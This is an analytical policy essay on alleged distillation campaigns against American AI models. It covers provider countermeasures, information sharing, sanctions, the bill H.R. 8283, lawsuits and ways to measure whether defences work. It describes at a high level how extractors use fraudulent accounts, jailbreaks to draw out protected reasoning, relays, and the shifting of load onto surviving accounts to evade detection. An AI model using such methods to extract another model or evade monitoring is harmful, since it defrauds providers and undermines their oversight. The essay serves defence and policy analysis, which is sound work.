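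The difference matters to honest customers because two-thirds of the flagged accounts were innocent in the earlier example with a 1% false-positive rate. A banned customer can appeal, but one who is given worse answers without being told has no reason to, and may put faulty code into a product. Professional model evaluators are especially at risk, since Khilar's monitor flagged honest benchmark runs about as often as campaigns. If a provider moved these evaluators to a weaker model, they would publish scores for the wrong model.

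The agencies say providers should tell AI safety researchers and outside evaluators about such changes. This helps researchers the provider knows, but not scientists who buy access through resellers, who could not tell whether the reseller or the provider had swapped the model. Impostors could also request this notice, since fraudulent accounts have already exploited research programmes.

Supporters of the advice can reply that some of the changes leave the answer correct. A customer loses little if a proof takes an unusual route. But the extractor may lose just as little, because a proof complete enough for a mathematician is also complete enough to train on. Javaheri and colleagues argue that leaving out steps, by contrast, would hurt both the researcher and the extractor.

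The agencies also say that the accused companies check their data for countermeasures. This is easiest where answers are clearly right or wrong, as in mathematics or code. If a provider spoils 10% of its answers and the extractor finds and removes 90% of those, only about 1% of the remaining data is bad. Legal advice is much harder to test, but honest customers would also be slower to notice errors in it.

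Countermeasures can still hinder an extractor after it discovers them. In this example, it would need about 10% more requests to replace the discarded answers, which would hardly deter a company with thousands of accounts. The safeguards that reportedly made Zhipu give up on Claude Fable are more encouraging, but they restrict what the model will answer about cybersecurity and don't depend on deceiving customers. Javaheri and colleagues think the loss of usefulness is worth accepting in such a narrow and dangerous field.

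When an account is only suspected of copying, a usage cap, an identity check or a separate watermark key does less harm than secretly giving it worse answers. Secret changes are easier to justify once several independent kinds of evidence have confirmed an extraction campaign. The provider should record which answers it altered so that it can warn and compensate any customer who turns out to be honest.

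## Sharing evidence and using the law

A campaign that one provider drives off may simply move to a competitor, as allegedly happened when Zhipu gave up on Claude Fable. According to the NSA, CISA and FBI, the accused companies also spread their work over several providers to avoid detection at any single one and to collect the best features of each model. Each provider therefore sees only part of a campaign, and the one with the weakest controls may serve most of it.

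### What providers can tell each other

The three agencies want model providers, cloud platforms and API aggregators to compare their records, because each holds different information about the same customer.

By April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun to share information about suspected distillation, according to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*. Some of this coordination runs through the Frontier Model Forum. According to Just Security, the most useful things to share are technical traces of an intrusion, the signatures of fraudulent account networks, and attackers' new techniques. A fixed prompt like the one in Alibaba's alleged campaign would be especially useful, because other providers can search for it immediately and it doesn't identify individual customers.

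Sharing can also spread mistakes, depending on when providers act on each other's flags. Suppose, with invented figures, that honest customers use the same 10,000 payment cards at three providers, and that a campaign uses the same 100 cards at all three. Each provider flags 60% of the campaign's cards and wrongly flags 1% of the honest customers' cards, and their errors are independent.

| Rule for blocking a card | Campaign cards blocked, of 100 | Honest cards blocked, of 10,000 |
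|---|---|---|
| Each provider uses only its own flags | 60 | 100 |
| One flag from any provider is enough | 94 | 297 |
| At least two providers must flag it | 65 | 3 |

Blocking every card that any provider flags catches most of the campaign but triples the harm to honest customers. Blocking only after a second flag catches slightly more than a provider would catch alone, with hardly any mistakes. But in practice, providers' errors are correlated. A university that runs the same benchmark on three models could look suspicious to all three. A provider should therefore share the reason for a flag, and the others should check their own logs before they ban anyone.

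The companies shared little information about distillation because they were unsure what antitrust guidance allows, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Just Security. Just Security argues that narrow exchanges of security information would probably survive in court, where a judge would weigh their benefits against any harm to competition, but that lawyers would have to review each exchange separately. Agreeing to refuse a customer is riskier than sharing data. If the three leading providers agreed to refuse service to the same start-up, the start-up could accuse them of conspiring to keep out a rival.

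The Law Reform Institute, which employs the Just Security article's author, has asked the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission to confirm that such sharing is acceptable, as they did for cybersecurity information in 2014. Congress wrote that earlier position into the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. The Act was due to expire on 30 September 2026, so a provider should check whether Congress renewed it before relying on it. The Act's definition of a cybersecurity threat excludes conduct that only breaks consumer terms of service, so its protection was clearer for information about stolen keys than for information about distillation alone.

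Privacy law also limits what providers can exchange. Payment cards and network addresses can identify people, and European data protection law still applies to scrambled identifiers if someone can link them back to a person. Companies may process such data to prevent fraud, but they have to show that each use is necessary. Conversations need the most care. If Anthropic had sent a competitor the transcripts from Moonshot's alleged relay, it would also have shared the live passwords in them.

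### Promises and threats from Washington

In a memo of April 2026, the White House committed to telling American AI companies what it knows about the campaigns, helping them coordinate with each other, working with them on best practices, and exploring ways to hold the foreign actors accountable. *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks* (Uren, 2026) reports that the State Department also told its diplomats to raise the matter with other governments and sent a formal complaint to Beijing. China's embassy in Washington called the accusations "pure slander".

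None of these steps directly penalises extractors, and companies can ignore the September advisory. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards* describes another voluntary measure, a House bill introduced on 22 October. It would have NIST, the US standards agency, define distillation attacks with industry and develop standards for detecting them. A common definition would at least let providers compare their counts of attacks.

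Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made the first explicit threat on 22 July, when he said that sanctions and Entity List designations "will be on the table" for Chinese firms whose covert distillation amounts to intellectual property theft (Güldoğan, 2026, *US says Chinese companies could face sanctions for AI intellectual property theft*).

The Entity List is the Commerce Department's trade blacklist. American companies need a licence to send a listed company goods, software or technology, and the department will probably refuse it. Officials can list a company without proving anything in court. Just Security explains that they need only reasonable cause to believe, based on specific facts, that the company has acted against US national security or foreign policy interests or poses a significant risk of doing so.

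A listing makes it harder for a company to buy American products, but it doesn't stop the company from using a false account. The department listed Zhipu in January 2025 for helping to modernise China's military. Anthropic alleges that Zhipu was extracting Claude's reasoning in June 2026. Listed Chinese companies have also set up new subsidiaries within weeks to continue their business.

The government has also been reluctant to use the list. The Straits Times' *US holds off blacklisting China’s DeepSeek, more than 100 firms* (2026) reported in June that an interagency committee had approved DeepSeek for listing in 2025, but the administration held back to avoid raising tensions with China. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* reports that in November the Commerce Department listed Megaspeed, a company suspected of diverting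 AI chips to China. By early December the department had apparently listed no one for distillation.

Just Security recommends escalating in phases. The government would first list the laboratories, then bar American cloud companies from supplying them with computing power for training and sanction individual executives and proxy operators. If the laboratories carried on, it would freeze their property and forbid Americans to deal with them. Each step would have conditions for lifting it, because a company that has already suffered the full penalty has little reason to change. The last step would also affect American firms that have built products on Chinese open-weight models, and China could retaliate by restricting exports of rare earths.

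Uren doubts that the measures in the April memo will stop the campaigns. He considers them reasonable but compares them with two decades of weak American responses to Chinese intellectual property theft. He expects China's laboratories to work around them because the technology is so valuable. The dates in the companies' reports support him so far. Alibaba's largest alleged campaign began shortly after the memo, and the heaviest extraction attempts that OpenAI reported came two and three days after Bessent's threat. But nobody has yet faced sanctions for distillation, so the dates show only that warnings failed to deter the campaigns.

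### House bill 8283

The main proposal in Congress is H.R. 8283, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), which Representatives Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar introduced on 15 April. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version 43 to 0, according to the bill tracker in The Lobby News' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026).

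H.R. 8283 does not appear to have become law. Hansen (2026) was still urging Congress to pass it in mid-November, in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*. Supporters hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill. In early December, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders had agreed to attach three bills on chips. H.R. 8283 was not one of them, although the leaders had not yet released the full package.

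The details below come from the bill as introduced, and the committee's amendments may have changed some of them. The bill defines a "model extraction attack" as extracting a closed model's capabilities without authorisation, to train or improve another model, by getting around access controls, using false credentials, or breaking terms that forbid such training. A foreign developer that distils under its own name therefore commits an attack if the terms forbid it.

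The bill's sponsors are mainly concerned with China and Russia, but its definition of an "entity of concern" includes any foreign person who carries out such an attack. A French start-up could therefore appear on the public list of attackers that the State Department would keep, while an American company that did the same thing could not.

The government would have 180 days to identify attackers and the foreign sellers who supply them with accounts. Within another 30 days, a committee of officials would vote on whether to add companies to the Entity List. As written, the text limits that vote to companies identified after the first assessment, which would exclude those named in the assessment itself. The president could freeze the property of either group but would not have to.

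Officials could infer the purpose of the requests from their volume, their focus on particular skills, the use of coordinated accounts, and timing that matches another model's development. Honest benchmark runs can show several of these signs too. The accused might never see the evidence, because the State Department could not publish a provider's confidential information without the provider's permission.

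The Center for Data Innovation (2026), a technology policy think tank, accepts that existing law is probably too weak for campaigns on this scale but wants a narrower bill. 何 (2026), in *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新*, reports similar proposals. Under these proposals, an attack would have to combine deliberate account fraud with systematic extraction to be covered, and the government would publish a summary of the evidence against everyone on the list. By contrast, *AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a memo from the policy institute IAPS, calls for more specific accountability measures and more cooperation with industry.

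The narrower definition seems better. Terms of service are private contracts that a provider can rewrite at any time, so the broad version would let a company decide what exposes a foreigner to federal sanctions. Under the narrower definition, a developer that distilled openly would escape sanctions, but it would be the easiest for a provider to ban or sue.

### What a provider could claim in court

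A provider can sue without waiting for Congress, but it has to name a defendant and present evidence that the other side can challenge. The closest test so far came from OpenEvidence, which runs a medical chatbot for doctors. In February 2025 it sued a competitor, Pathway Medical, in federal court in Massachusetts. It alleged that Pathway used stolen credentials and dozens of malicious prompts to attack OpenEvidence's platform and copy its trade secrets, mainly the chatbot's system prompt.

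According to JD Supra, Pathway replied that OpenEvidence had not alleged access to anything non-public and that questioning a public chatbot is lawful reverse engineering. No judge ruled on that argument. Doximity, a larger company, bought Pathway, and OpenEvidence dropped the suit in October 2025 to pursue the same allegations in a separate case against Doximity, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025).

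In that case OpenEvidence alleged that Doximity's executives and employees had posed as doctors by misusing physicians' identification numbers. Doximity denied the allegations and countersued for defamation and false advertising. OpenEvidence dropped its trade-secret claims, and in January 2026 Judge Richard Stearns allowed its claims for computer fraud, breach of contract and unjust enrichment to proceed, along with Doximity's counterclaims. The companies told the court in October that they had agreed to settle, according to *Medical AI Platforms Report Settlement Amid Discovery Battle* (Manganis, 2026). OpenEvidence had already settled a third suit, against Veracity Health. None of the three suits produced a final ruling, and all concerned a competing product's secrets rather than the bulk collection of answers for training.

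Breach of terms is the simplest claim. The provider has to show that the defendant accepted the terms, broke them and caused a loss. But the person who accepted them may be an Indonesian recruit who sold the account for a dollar, and a developer that bought transcripts from a data vendor may never have accepted them. The loss is hard to calculate because an extractor who uses the API pays for every token. An American judgment is also hard to enforce against a company with no assets in the United States.

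The main federal law on computer misuse is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which forbids accessing a computer without authorisation or exceeding authorised access. A company that sues under it usually also has to show at least $5,000 in losses within a year. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people do not exceed their authorised access merely by misusing information they were entitled to obtain. That ruling helps a laboratory that buys answers in its own name and then trains on them, but is much less help to one that uses stolen API keys or keeps opening accounts under false names after a ban. Judge Stearns's ruling is encouraging for providers in such cases, but he allowed the claim to proceed without deciding whether anyone had broken the law.

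A trade-secret claim requires information that is valuable because it is secret, reasonable steps to protect it, and a defendant who improperly acquired, disclosed or used it. A model's protected reasoning fits these requirements better than its ordinary answers, because providers encrypt the reasoning and try to block its extraction but sell the answers to almost anyone. Troutman Pepper Locke (2025), a law firm, asks whether details that a model freely gives out can still be secret. Collecting information in bulk may also make the acquisition improper. In *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), a federal appeals court held that taking millions of insurance quotes with a bot could be improper even though anyone could request a single quote.

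Proving what the defendant did with a secret is harder still. A federal judge twice dismissed xAI's suit over code that former employees allegedly took to OpenAI. Mondaq's *XAI V. OpenAI* (2026) explains that xAI had to show wrongdoing by OpenAI itself, not only by people it hired. A provider that traced extraction to one researcher's account could face the same objection from the researcher's employer. The provider would then have to prove that the finished model used the secret, which Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* calls one of the hardest questions in such cases. A watermark that passed into the student model could help prove this, if the developer had not removed it.

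Copyright is a provider's weakest claim over a model's ordinary answers. American law protects only works with a human author, as a federal appeals court confirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), so there may be no copyright in an answer that a model wrote by itself. Providers' terms also commonly give customers any rights in the output. Copyright is more likely to protect a system prompt, because people usually write it. OpenEvidence also relied on the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works. It would have had to show that its chatbot's defences counted as such a lock.

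A lawsuit also exposes the provider's own records. 何 (2026), in *醫療 AI 數據竊取疑雲落幕 OpenEvidence、Doximity 訴訟和解*, reports that OpenEvidence settled while facing a deadline to hand over important messages. An AI company that keeps its attribution methods private for security would have to disclose at least some of them to the defendant's lawyers, although a court can limit who else sees them.

The table gives a rough guide to how American law treats different conduct by a foreign company.

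| What the company does | Most promising claim | Main difficulty | Attack under H.R. 8283 as introduced? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys answers in its own name and trains a competing model | Breach of terms | Showing a loss | Yes |
| Collects ordinary answers for training through false accounts | Computer misuse | Linking the accounts to the company | Yes |
| Uses false accounts and jailbreaks to train on protected reasoning | Computer misuse, trade secrets | Proving what the company took and used | Yes |
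| Trains on transcripts from a data vendor | Possibly trade secrets | It sent no requests and may have accepted no terms | Unclear |
| Uses a reseller's false accounts but trains nothing | Breach of terms | Little or no loss | No, but the reseller might be listed |

### Whether it is theft

American officials mostly describe these campaigns as theft. Huizenga has called model extraction theft of American intellectual property, and the House's China committee wants the Commerce Department to treat it as industrial espionage, The Straits Times reports. The companies argue that they spend billions on a model and a competitor then gets part of the benefit by lying about who it is. China's Ministry of Commerce replies that distillation is a neutral, widely used technique.

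These positions are partly about different things. The ministry is right about distillation as a technique, as even the three American agencies accept. But that does not excuse using false names or stolen cards, which is wrong whatever the accounts are used for. The false accounts also do not make distillation itself illegal. A laboratory that signed up honestly and had permission could train on the same answers without wronging anyone.

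Critics object that the accusers built their own models from other people's work without permission. After Anthropic's February report, Elon Musk called the company "guilty of stealing training data at massive scale", according to Just Security. Musk is open to the same objection, since he has testified that xAI partly distilled OpenAI's technology, but authors and publishers have made similar complaints in court. Just Security answers that the campaigns used tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts, that American courts can deal with American companies' infringements, and that the government has a security interest regardless of what the companies did. Those are good reasons for the government to act, but they don't give Anthropic a stronger claim to its models' answers than novelists have to their novels.

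*Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025) may offer a fairer way to judge both sides. A federal judge considered the training of Claude separately from how Anthropic obtained the books, and held that training on them was fair use but building a library from pirated copies was not. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case. Under the same approach, fraud and breach of contract describe most of the alleged extraction more accurately than theft does. Theft does apply to stolen API keys and payment cards, and may also apply to taking protected reasoning if a court accepts that reasoning as a trade secret.

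## Judging whether the defences work

Anthropic reports that the amount of reasoning distillers extract has fallen by 90% to 99%, and OpenAI reports that attacks on its newest model succeed less than 1% of the time. A regulator, an investor or the provider's board needs more than one such figure to judge a defence, because any one figure can improve while extraction continues.

### What to ask a provider for

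| Measure | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction success against attackers who adapt | How hard the model is to exploit with the methods tested | How often real extractors try, and what other methods would achieve |
| Volume still leaving the platform | Losses to the campaigns the provider found | Losses to the campaigns it missed |
| Time to ban | How quickly the provider closes accounts it identifies | How many accounts it never identifies |
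| Harm to legitimate users | What the defence costs customers | Customers who leave without complaining |
| Movement to other providers | Whether extraction stopped or went elsewhere | Extraction from providers that don't share data |
| Effect on the rival's model | Whether the defence slowed the rival | Which of several causes slowed it |

A measured success rate goes out of date when attackers find a new technique, so an assessor should ask who ran the test and when, and whether anyone has repeated it. Clubic notes that the evidence for Anthropic's protections so far comes from internal evaluations.

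Providers need to compare the volume of extraction that remains after a defence with the amount a student model needs. Nathan Lambert's *How distillation is used today* puts the usual set of examples for imitation at around a million prompts with high-quality answers. Alibaba allegedly collected 151 million exchanges. Cutting that by 90% to 99% would have left between 1.5 million and 15 million, which might still be enough for imitation training. The comparison is rough because many exchanges are repetitive or useless, but it shows why a provider should report the amount that remains as well as the percentage cut.

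The average time to ban is a poor measure of losses unless the provider also reports how many exchanges each account collected before it was banned, since a fast program can collect more in two hours than a slow one does in a week.

Measuring harm to customers means reviewing a sample of blocked requests and deciding which were legitimate. Toner told senators that many measures against distillation would probably flag legitimate activity too. She also warned that too narrow a focus on distillation could draw attention away from break-ins and dishonest employees, so an assessor might ask what other work the security team gave up to defend against distillation. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* suggests that the defences might cost Anthropic 5% to 7% of its revenue, but that figure covers all customers who break its terms, not just distillers.

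No provider can measure by itself how much extraction moves to its competitors, and a developer may not see all the requests to its own model. According to CNAS, Amazon promises its cloud customers that it won't share their inputs or the models' outputs with the models' developers. An assessor should therefore ask whether a developer's count includes requests that arrived through cloud platforms.

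### A good detector with bad labels

Several of these measures depend on the provider knowing which accounts were extracting model behaviour. Lee (2026), in *Inference-Layer Security*, tested what happens when it doesn't. No public dataset of real traffic labels which users were malicious, so Lee simulated traffic for an imaginary AI company, with ordinary users, several kinds of attacker, and a platform that limited and suspended accounts. Lee then trained a detector to judge each session, using the imperfect labels that a real safety team would have.

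Lee scored the detector by AUPRC, the area under the precision–recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged sessions that are malicious, and recall is the share of malicious sessions that the detector flags. A lower threshold catches more attackers but usually brings more false alarms. AUPRC averages the precision over every level of recall,

AUPRC = ∫ precision d(recall), with recall running from 0 to 1.

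A perfect detector scores 1, and one that guesses at random scores about the share of sessions that are malicious.

Suppose a detector ranks four sessions by suspicion and puts the two malicious ones first. Its precision is 1 after it flags the first session and after it flags the second, so its AUPRC is 1. Now suppose the safety team never learned that the top session was malicious. Under the team's labels, the only malicious session is in second place, and the detector has to flag two sessions to reach it. Its precision there is 1/2, so its AUPRC drops to 0.5 although the ranking hasn't changed.

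Lee graded one detector against three sets of labels. The first set, the simulator's record, is always right. The confirmed labels are investigators' verdicts, which are reliable but late and incomplete. The operational labels come from the platform's suspensions and also include false accusations and mistakes about the type of attack.

| Labels used for grading | Sessions labelled malicious | AUPRC | Malicious sessions caught* | Flags that are correct* |
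|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator's record | 3.22% | 0.993 | 99.3% | 76.7% |
| Confirmed | 0.70% | 0.609 | 80.1% | 36.0% |
| Operational | 1.47% | 0.313 | 37.9% | 36.0% |

*At a false-positive rate of 1%, counted by the labels in that row.

Missing labels explain much of the drop. Among 100,000 sessions, 3,220 were malicious, but the operational labels marked only 1,470. Even if all 1,470 labels were right, a perfect detector would flag all 3,220 malicious sessions and 1,750 of those flags would be counted as false positives. A provider that trusted these labels might discard a detector that was working well.

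Bad labels can also make a detector look better than it is. If the labels come only from accounts that the provider's old rules suspended, a new detector that copies those rules will score well even though it misses the same campaigns the old rules missed.

The score of 0.993 is higher than we should expect on real traffic. Lee built certain habits into the simulated attackers, such as sharing devices and steadily covering new subjects, and the detector relied on similar signals to find them. Lee does not settle how circular this makes the test. The simulation shows convincingly that poor labels can make a good detector look bad, but the size of the gap at a real company could be quite different.

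The detector was also weaker on distillation than on malicious sessions in general, with an AUPRC of 0.794 measured against the simulator's record. Its scores ranked distillers fairly high, but when Lee assigned each session to the most probable of nine categories, almost none were labelled as distillation, because more than 96% of sessions were honest. Setting a separate threshold for each type of attack raised the detector's F1 score for distillation (a combination of precision and recall at a single setting) from 0 to 0.65. An assessor should therefore check which sessions a detector flags as well as how well it ranks them.

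### Less extraction or worse detection

Detected extraction can fall because there is less extraction, because detection has got worse, or because investigators have not yet labelled recent sessions. Lee assumed that investigators eventually identify only 10% of distillation sessions, and that they make half of those identifications within about 90 days. Under the assumed spread of delays, they would have made about 1% of the identifications after 30 days and 92% after 180. A provider that compared last month's confirmed sessions with those from six months ago would therefore see a fall of about 98% even if nothing had changed. It can avoid this error by counting the confirmed sessions in each month's traffic after the same interval.

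The provider can measure its detection rate by planting extraction campaigns of its own without telling the team that runs the detector. Suppose detected extraction falls by 90%, from 900 million tokens a month to 90 million, and the detector caught 80% of the planted traffic before the fall but only 40% afterwards. The best estimates of the true volumes are 900/0.8 = 1,125 million tokens and 90/0.4 = 225 million, a fall of 80%. This correction works only to the extent that the planted campaigns resemble the real ones.

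Another estimate comes from comparing two detectors that use different evidence. If a detector that analyses requests finds 300 colluding accounts, a second that analyses timing finds 200, and 120 accounts are on both lists, then the second detector has found 40% of the first one's accounts. If it finds the same share of all colluding accounts, there are 200/0.4 = 500 in total, of which the two detectors together have found 380 and missed 120. The real number is probably higher, because both detectors find careless campaigns easily and may miss careful ones.

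A provider could also have people review a random sample of requests, which doesn't depend on any detector. But if one request in 10,000 is malicious, the low end of Lee's assumed range, reviewers would have to read ten million requests to find 1,000 malicious ones. They may also fail to recognise extraction.

Bans are a particularly poor measure of extraction. In Lee's simulation, the more sophisticated campaigns moved work from suspended accounts to the surviving ones, each of which could take on up to three times its usual load. On that assumption, a provider could ban two-thirds of a campaign's accounts without reducing how much the campaign collects.

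### The delays at Zhipu and Moonshot

The best outside evidence comes from anonymous sources familiar with two of the accused companies, Zhipu and Moonshot. They spoke to Reuters for a report of 26 November, published by The Business Times as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Zhipu had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, that month but had not done so. One source said that increasingly effective safeguards against distillation were part of the reason. Another said that safeguards had also slowed Moonshot's development.

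These accounts deserve some weight because they imply that both companies relied on distillation, which their staff have good reason not to admit. But people close to a late project may also prefer to blame outsiders. GLM-5.5 has roughly 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as the model behind Zhipu's latest release, GLM-5.4. A project of that size could easily run late for ordinary technical reasons.

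American limits on computing power are a separate cause of delay. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences for overseas data centres that provide Chinese companies with large amounts of advanced computing. Existing providers have 90 days to obtain one. GLM-5.5 was behind schedule before the rule took effect, so the rule can hardly explain that delay, although some suppliers may have become cautious in advance. It does explain the longer delays that the sources predict. Zhipu's release could slip to the first quarter of 2027 or later, and if Moonshot loses all overseas computing, the interval between its major releases could grow from six months to a year or more. No source said how many months the safeguards had delayed either company.

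Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that measures against distillation would affect some companies sooner, because they hinder the later training that produces intermediate releases. The computing limits would mainly hinder the huge early training runs behind flagship models. This division is plausible, but the reported delays only partly fit it. The model that safeguards allegedly delayed is a flagship, and Zhipu still released GLM-5.4 in late November.

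Reuters also reported that Moonshot began distilling from Google's and Meta's models as data from Anthropic's and OpenAI's became harder to get. If so, extraction from Anthropic's models may have fallen much more than Moonshot's supply of training data.

### Conversations bought second-hand

Tighter controls on extractors' accounts don't stop developers from buying other people's conversations with a model, as Anthropic says SenseTime did. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) describes such purchases as hard to prevent because legitimate users wrote the requests.

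The sale of a log happens later and elsewhere, so it doesn't affect the provider's measures of success rate, volume or time to ban. A log can also be sold to several developers, and each can train on it many times. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation was attractive because it allowed repeated use of one expensive query, according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*.

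Logs that a company buys normally lack the protected reasoning, because the user never saw it. The buyer also can't choose the questions, so a company that wants one narrow skill may have to discard most of what it buys. However, Lambert says that good prompts are often the hardest part of a training set to obtain, and logs include real users' prompts along with the answers. Logs from coding agents also show how the model used its tools, information that several of the accused companies allegedly wanted.

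A provider could estimate the size of this trade by buying samples from data vendors and checking them for its own models' answers. CNAS recommends more investigation of the intermediaries' scale, prices and locations, which would cover activity that no American provider sees.

CNAS also says that once one Chinese developer has trained a skill into its own model, other developers can distil the skill from that model without further contact with the original. A defence introduced today can't take back skills that earlier student models have already learned and passed on.

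### How much distillation contributes

Sokhansanj argues in Lawfare that policymakers should ask how much distillation contributes to the threat before they restrict models. The official statements give no clear answer. The NSA, CISA and FBI call distillation the core of the accused companies' strategy. The White House memo of April says that distilled copies do not match the original's full performance, although they can seem comparable on selected benchmarks. Both could be true, because a company can depend on a method that gives incomplete results.

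Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, disputes the memo, citing the cybersecurity skills of Zhipu's GLM 5.1 as a counterexample. A student model can overtake its teacher if its developer improves it further. Lambert, in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, says a version of Claude Sonnet once surpassed the larger Claude Opus, largely because Anthropic had distilled it well from Opus.

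People involved also give conflicting accounts. Moonshot told China's National Business Daily in July that Kimi K3's gains came from original changes to its architecture. According to The Straits Times, a US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

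Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), which contains some of the best quantitative analysis, examines whether distillation could make up for a tenfold disadvantage in computing power. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. When DeepSeek trained Qwen models on the output of its own R1, they matched models trained with at least hundreds of times as much computing power on a mathematics benchmark, but the saving on a science benchmark was only severalfold. Olmo 3, an American open model, outperformed similar models on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training text, though distillation was only part of its method. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can cut the computing power needed severalfold, but probably not tenfold. A fourfold saving would reduce a tenfold disadvantage to 2.5-fold.

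Epoch AI acknowledges weaknesses in the estimate, including its reliance on a few benchmarks. Smaller student models also learn much less. After training on R1's output, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% on a competition mathematics test, while one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%. R1 shows its full reasoning, which Claude and GPT hide, so an outsider distilling those models might gain less.

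Lambert estimated how much data was collected in the campaigns Anthropic described in February. At 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, Moonshot and MiniMax would have collected 150 to 400 billion tokens. He thought this was enough to meaningfully improve the later stages of training but not a crucial factor, and he called the effect of DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible. His judgement about DeepSeek has been out of date since the September disclosures. By the same method, the 12.1 million exchanges that Anthropic attributes to DeepSeek in two weeks of July would amount to 120 to 300 billion tokens.

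Lambert's main argument, though, doesn't depend on volume. He thinks distillation matters less as reinforcement learning grows, because a student model has to learn from its own attempts and another model's answers can't replace them. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, similarly describes distilled data as mostly a starting point, with the major gains coming from reinforcement learning. Hindustan Times draws the opposite conclusion from the same trend. American companies now spend more than half their computing power on techniques related to reinforcement learning, and a distiller can copy some of the resulting skills without paying for the search that produced them.

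OpenAI's student experiment gives Lambert some support, because reinforcement learning removed much of the advantage of seeing the exact reasoning. But both students had learned from the teacher's answers, so the experiment can't show how far a developer would get without a teacher.

Other researchers infer the effect of distillation from how far Chinese models trail American ones. The America First Policy Institute's *China’s Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* argues that a steady lag of a few months fits a cycle of distillation and release better than independent innovation. But Epoch AI estimates that the lag has ranged from four to 14 months since 2023, with an average of seven. A fairly stable lag could also arise if Chinese companies reproduced published ideas or kept about the same share of the world's computing power. Hindustan Times reports an estimate by Saif Khan of the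 Centre for Technology & Statecraft that the gap, currently three to six months, could almost double without distillation.

ByteDance offers a partial comparison, because its founder, Zhang Yiming, told staff in July not to distil other companies' models. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* cites a Chinese report that he thought distillation could keep closing the gap with the leaders but would hardly let a company surpass them. Hindustan Times reports that he also acknowledged ByteDance was falling behind because it didn't distil. This suggests that distillation helps a lot, although an executive whose models lag has an incentive to blame the lag on a principled decision.

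The effect of a defence also depends on what a blocked company would do instead. CNAS takes the small size of China's industry for expert-written training data as a sign that Chinese developers depend on distillation. The Zyphra researcher replies that China has plenty of experts who could write such data, and that companies distil because it is much cheaper and easier. If the researcher is right, a successful defence would raise these companies' costs and delay them, but not limit them permanently.

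Distillation probably saves the accused companies months of work and a lot of computing power, particularly in fields that are new to them. The evidence doesn't show that it is the main reason they keep pace.

### What data would settle it

The most direct test would be to train the same model twice, once with the distilled data and once without. CNAS explains that outsiders can't do this because they lack the Chinese developer's base model, private training data and distilled data, and because the training runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Smaller experiments are affordable and could show how the benefit of distillation changes with the student's size, the amount of data and the length of later reinforcement learning. To be useful, they should include a student trained without any of the teacher's output, with the money saved available for other data.

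Benchmark scores alone can't show whether the defences work. Chinese models do better at coding than on abstract puzzles, which could mean that coding skills are easier to distil. CNAS notes that the companies may equally have concentrated on coding because it makes money.

A better approach would compare companies before and after the new safeguards. Suppose a company that distils falls from six months behind the leaders to nine, while a similar company that doesn't distil falls from eight months behind to nine. The estimated effect of the safeguards is

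(9 − 6) − (9 − 8) = 2 months.

The new computing rule complicates the comparison, which needs companies that are otherwise alike. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted by VOA, says that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on overseas data centres, while Zhipu and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei on domestic systems. Zhipu and Moonshot should slow down by similar amounts if the safeguards are the main obstacle, but Moonshot should slow down more if the main obstacle is computing power.

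Judging whether the defences work will take time, because the number of months by which Chinese models trail the US frontier is a crude measure. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 points out that a model can catch up in coding while still trailing elsewhere, and that progress is visible only when companies release models. When major releases are six months or more apart, the timing of a single launch could easily hide a two-month effect.

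The accused companies could answer much sooner. Moonshot knows which data went into Kimi K3, and it may have tested earlier versions with and without some of that data. If it let an independent auditor examine its training and test records, they would provide better evidence than its denial or the American accusations.
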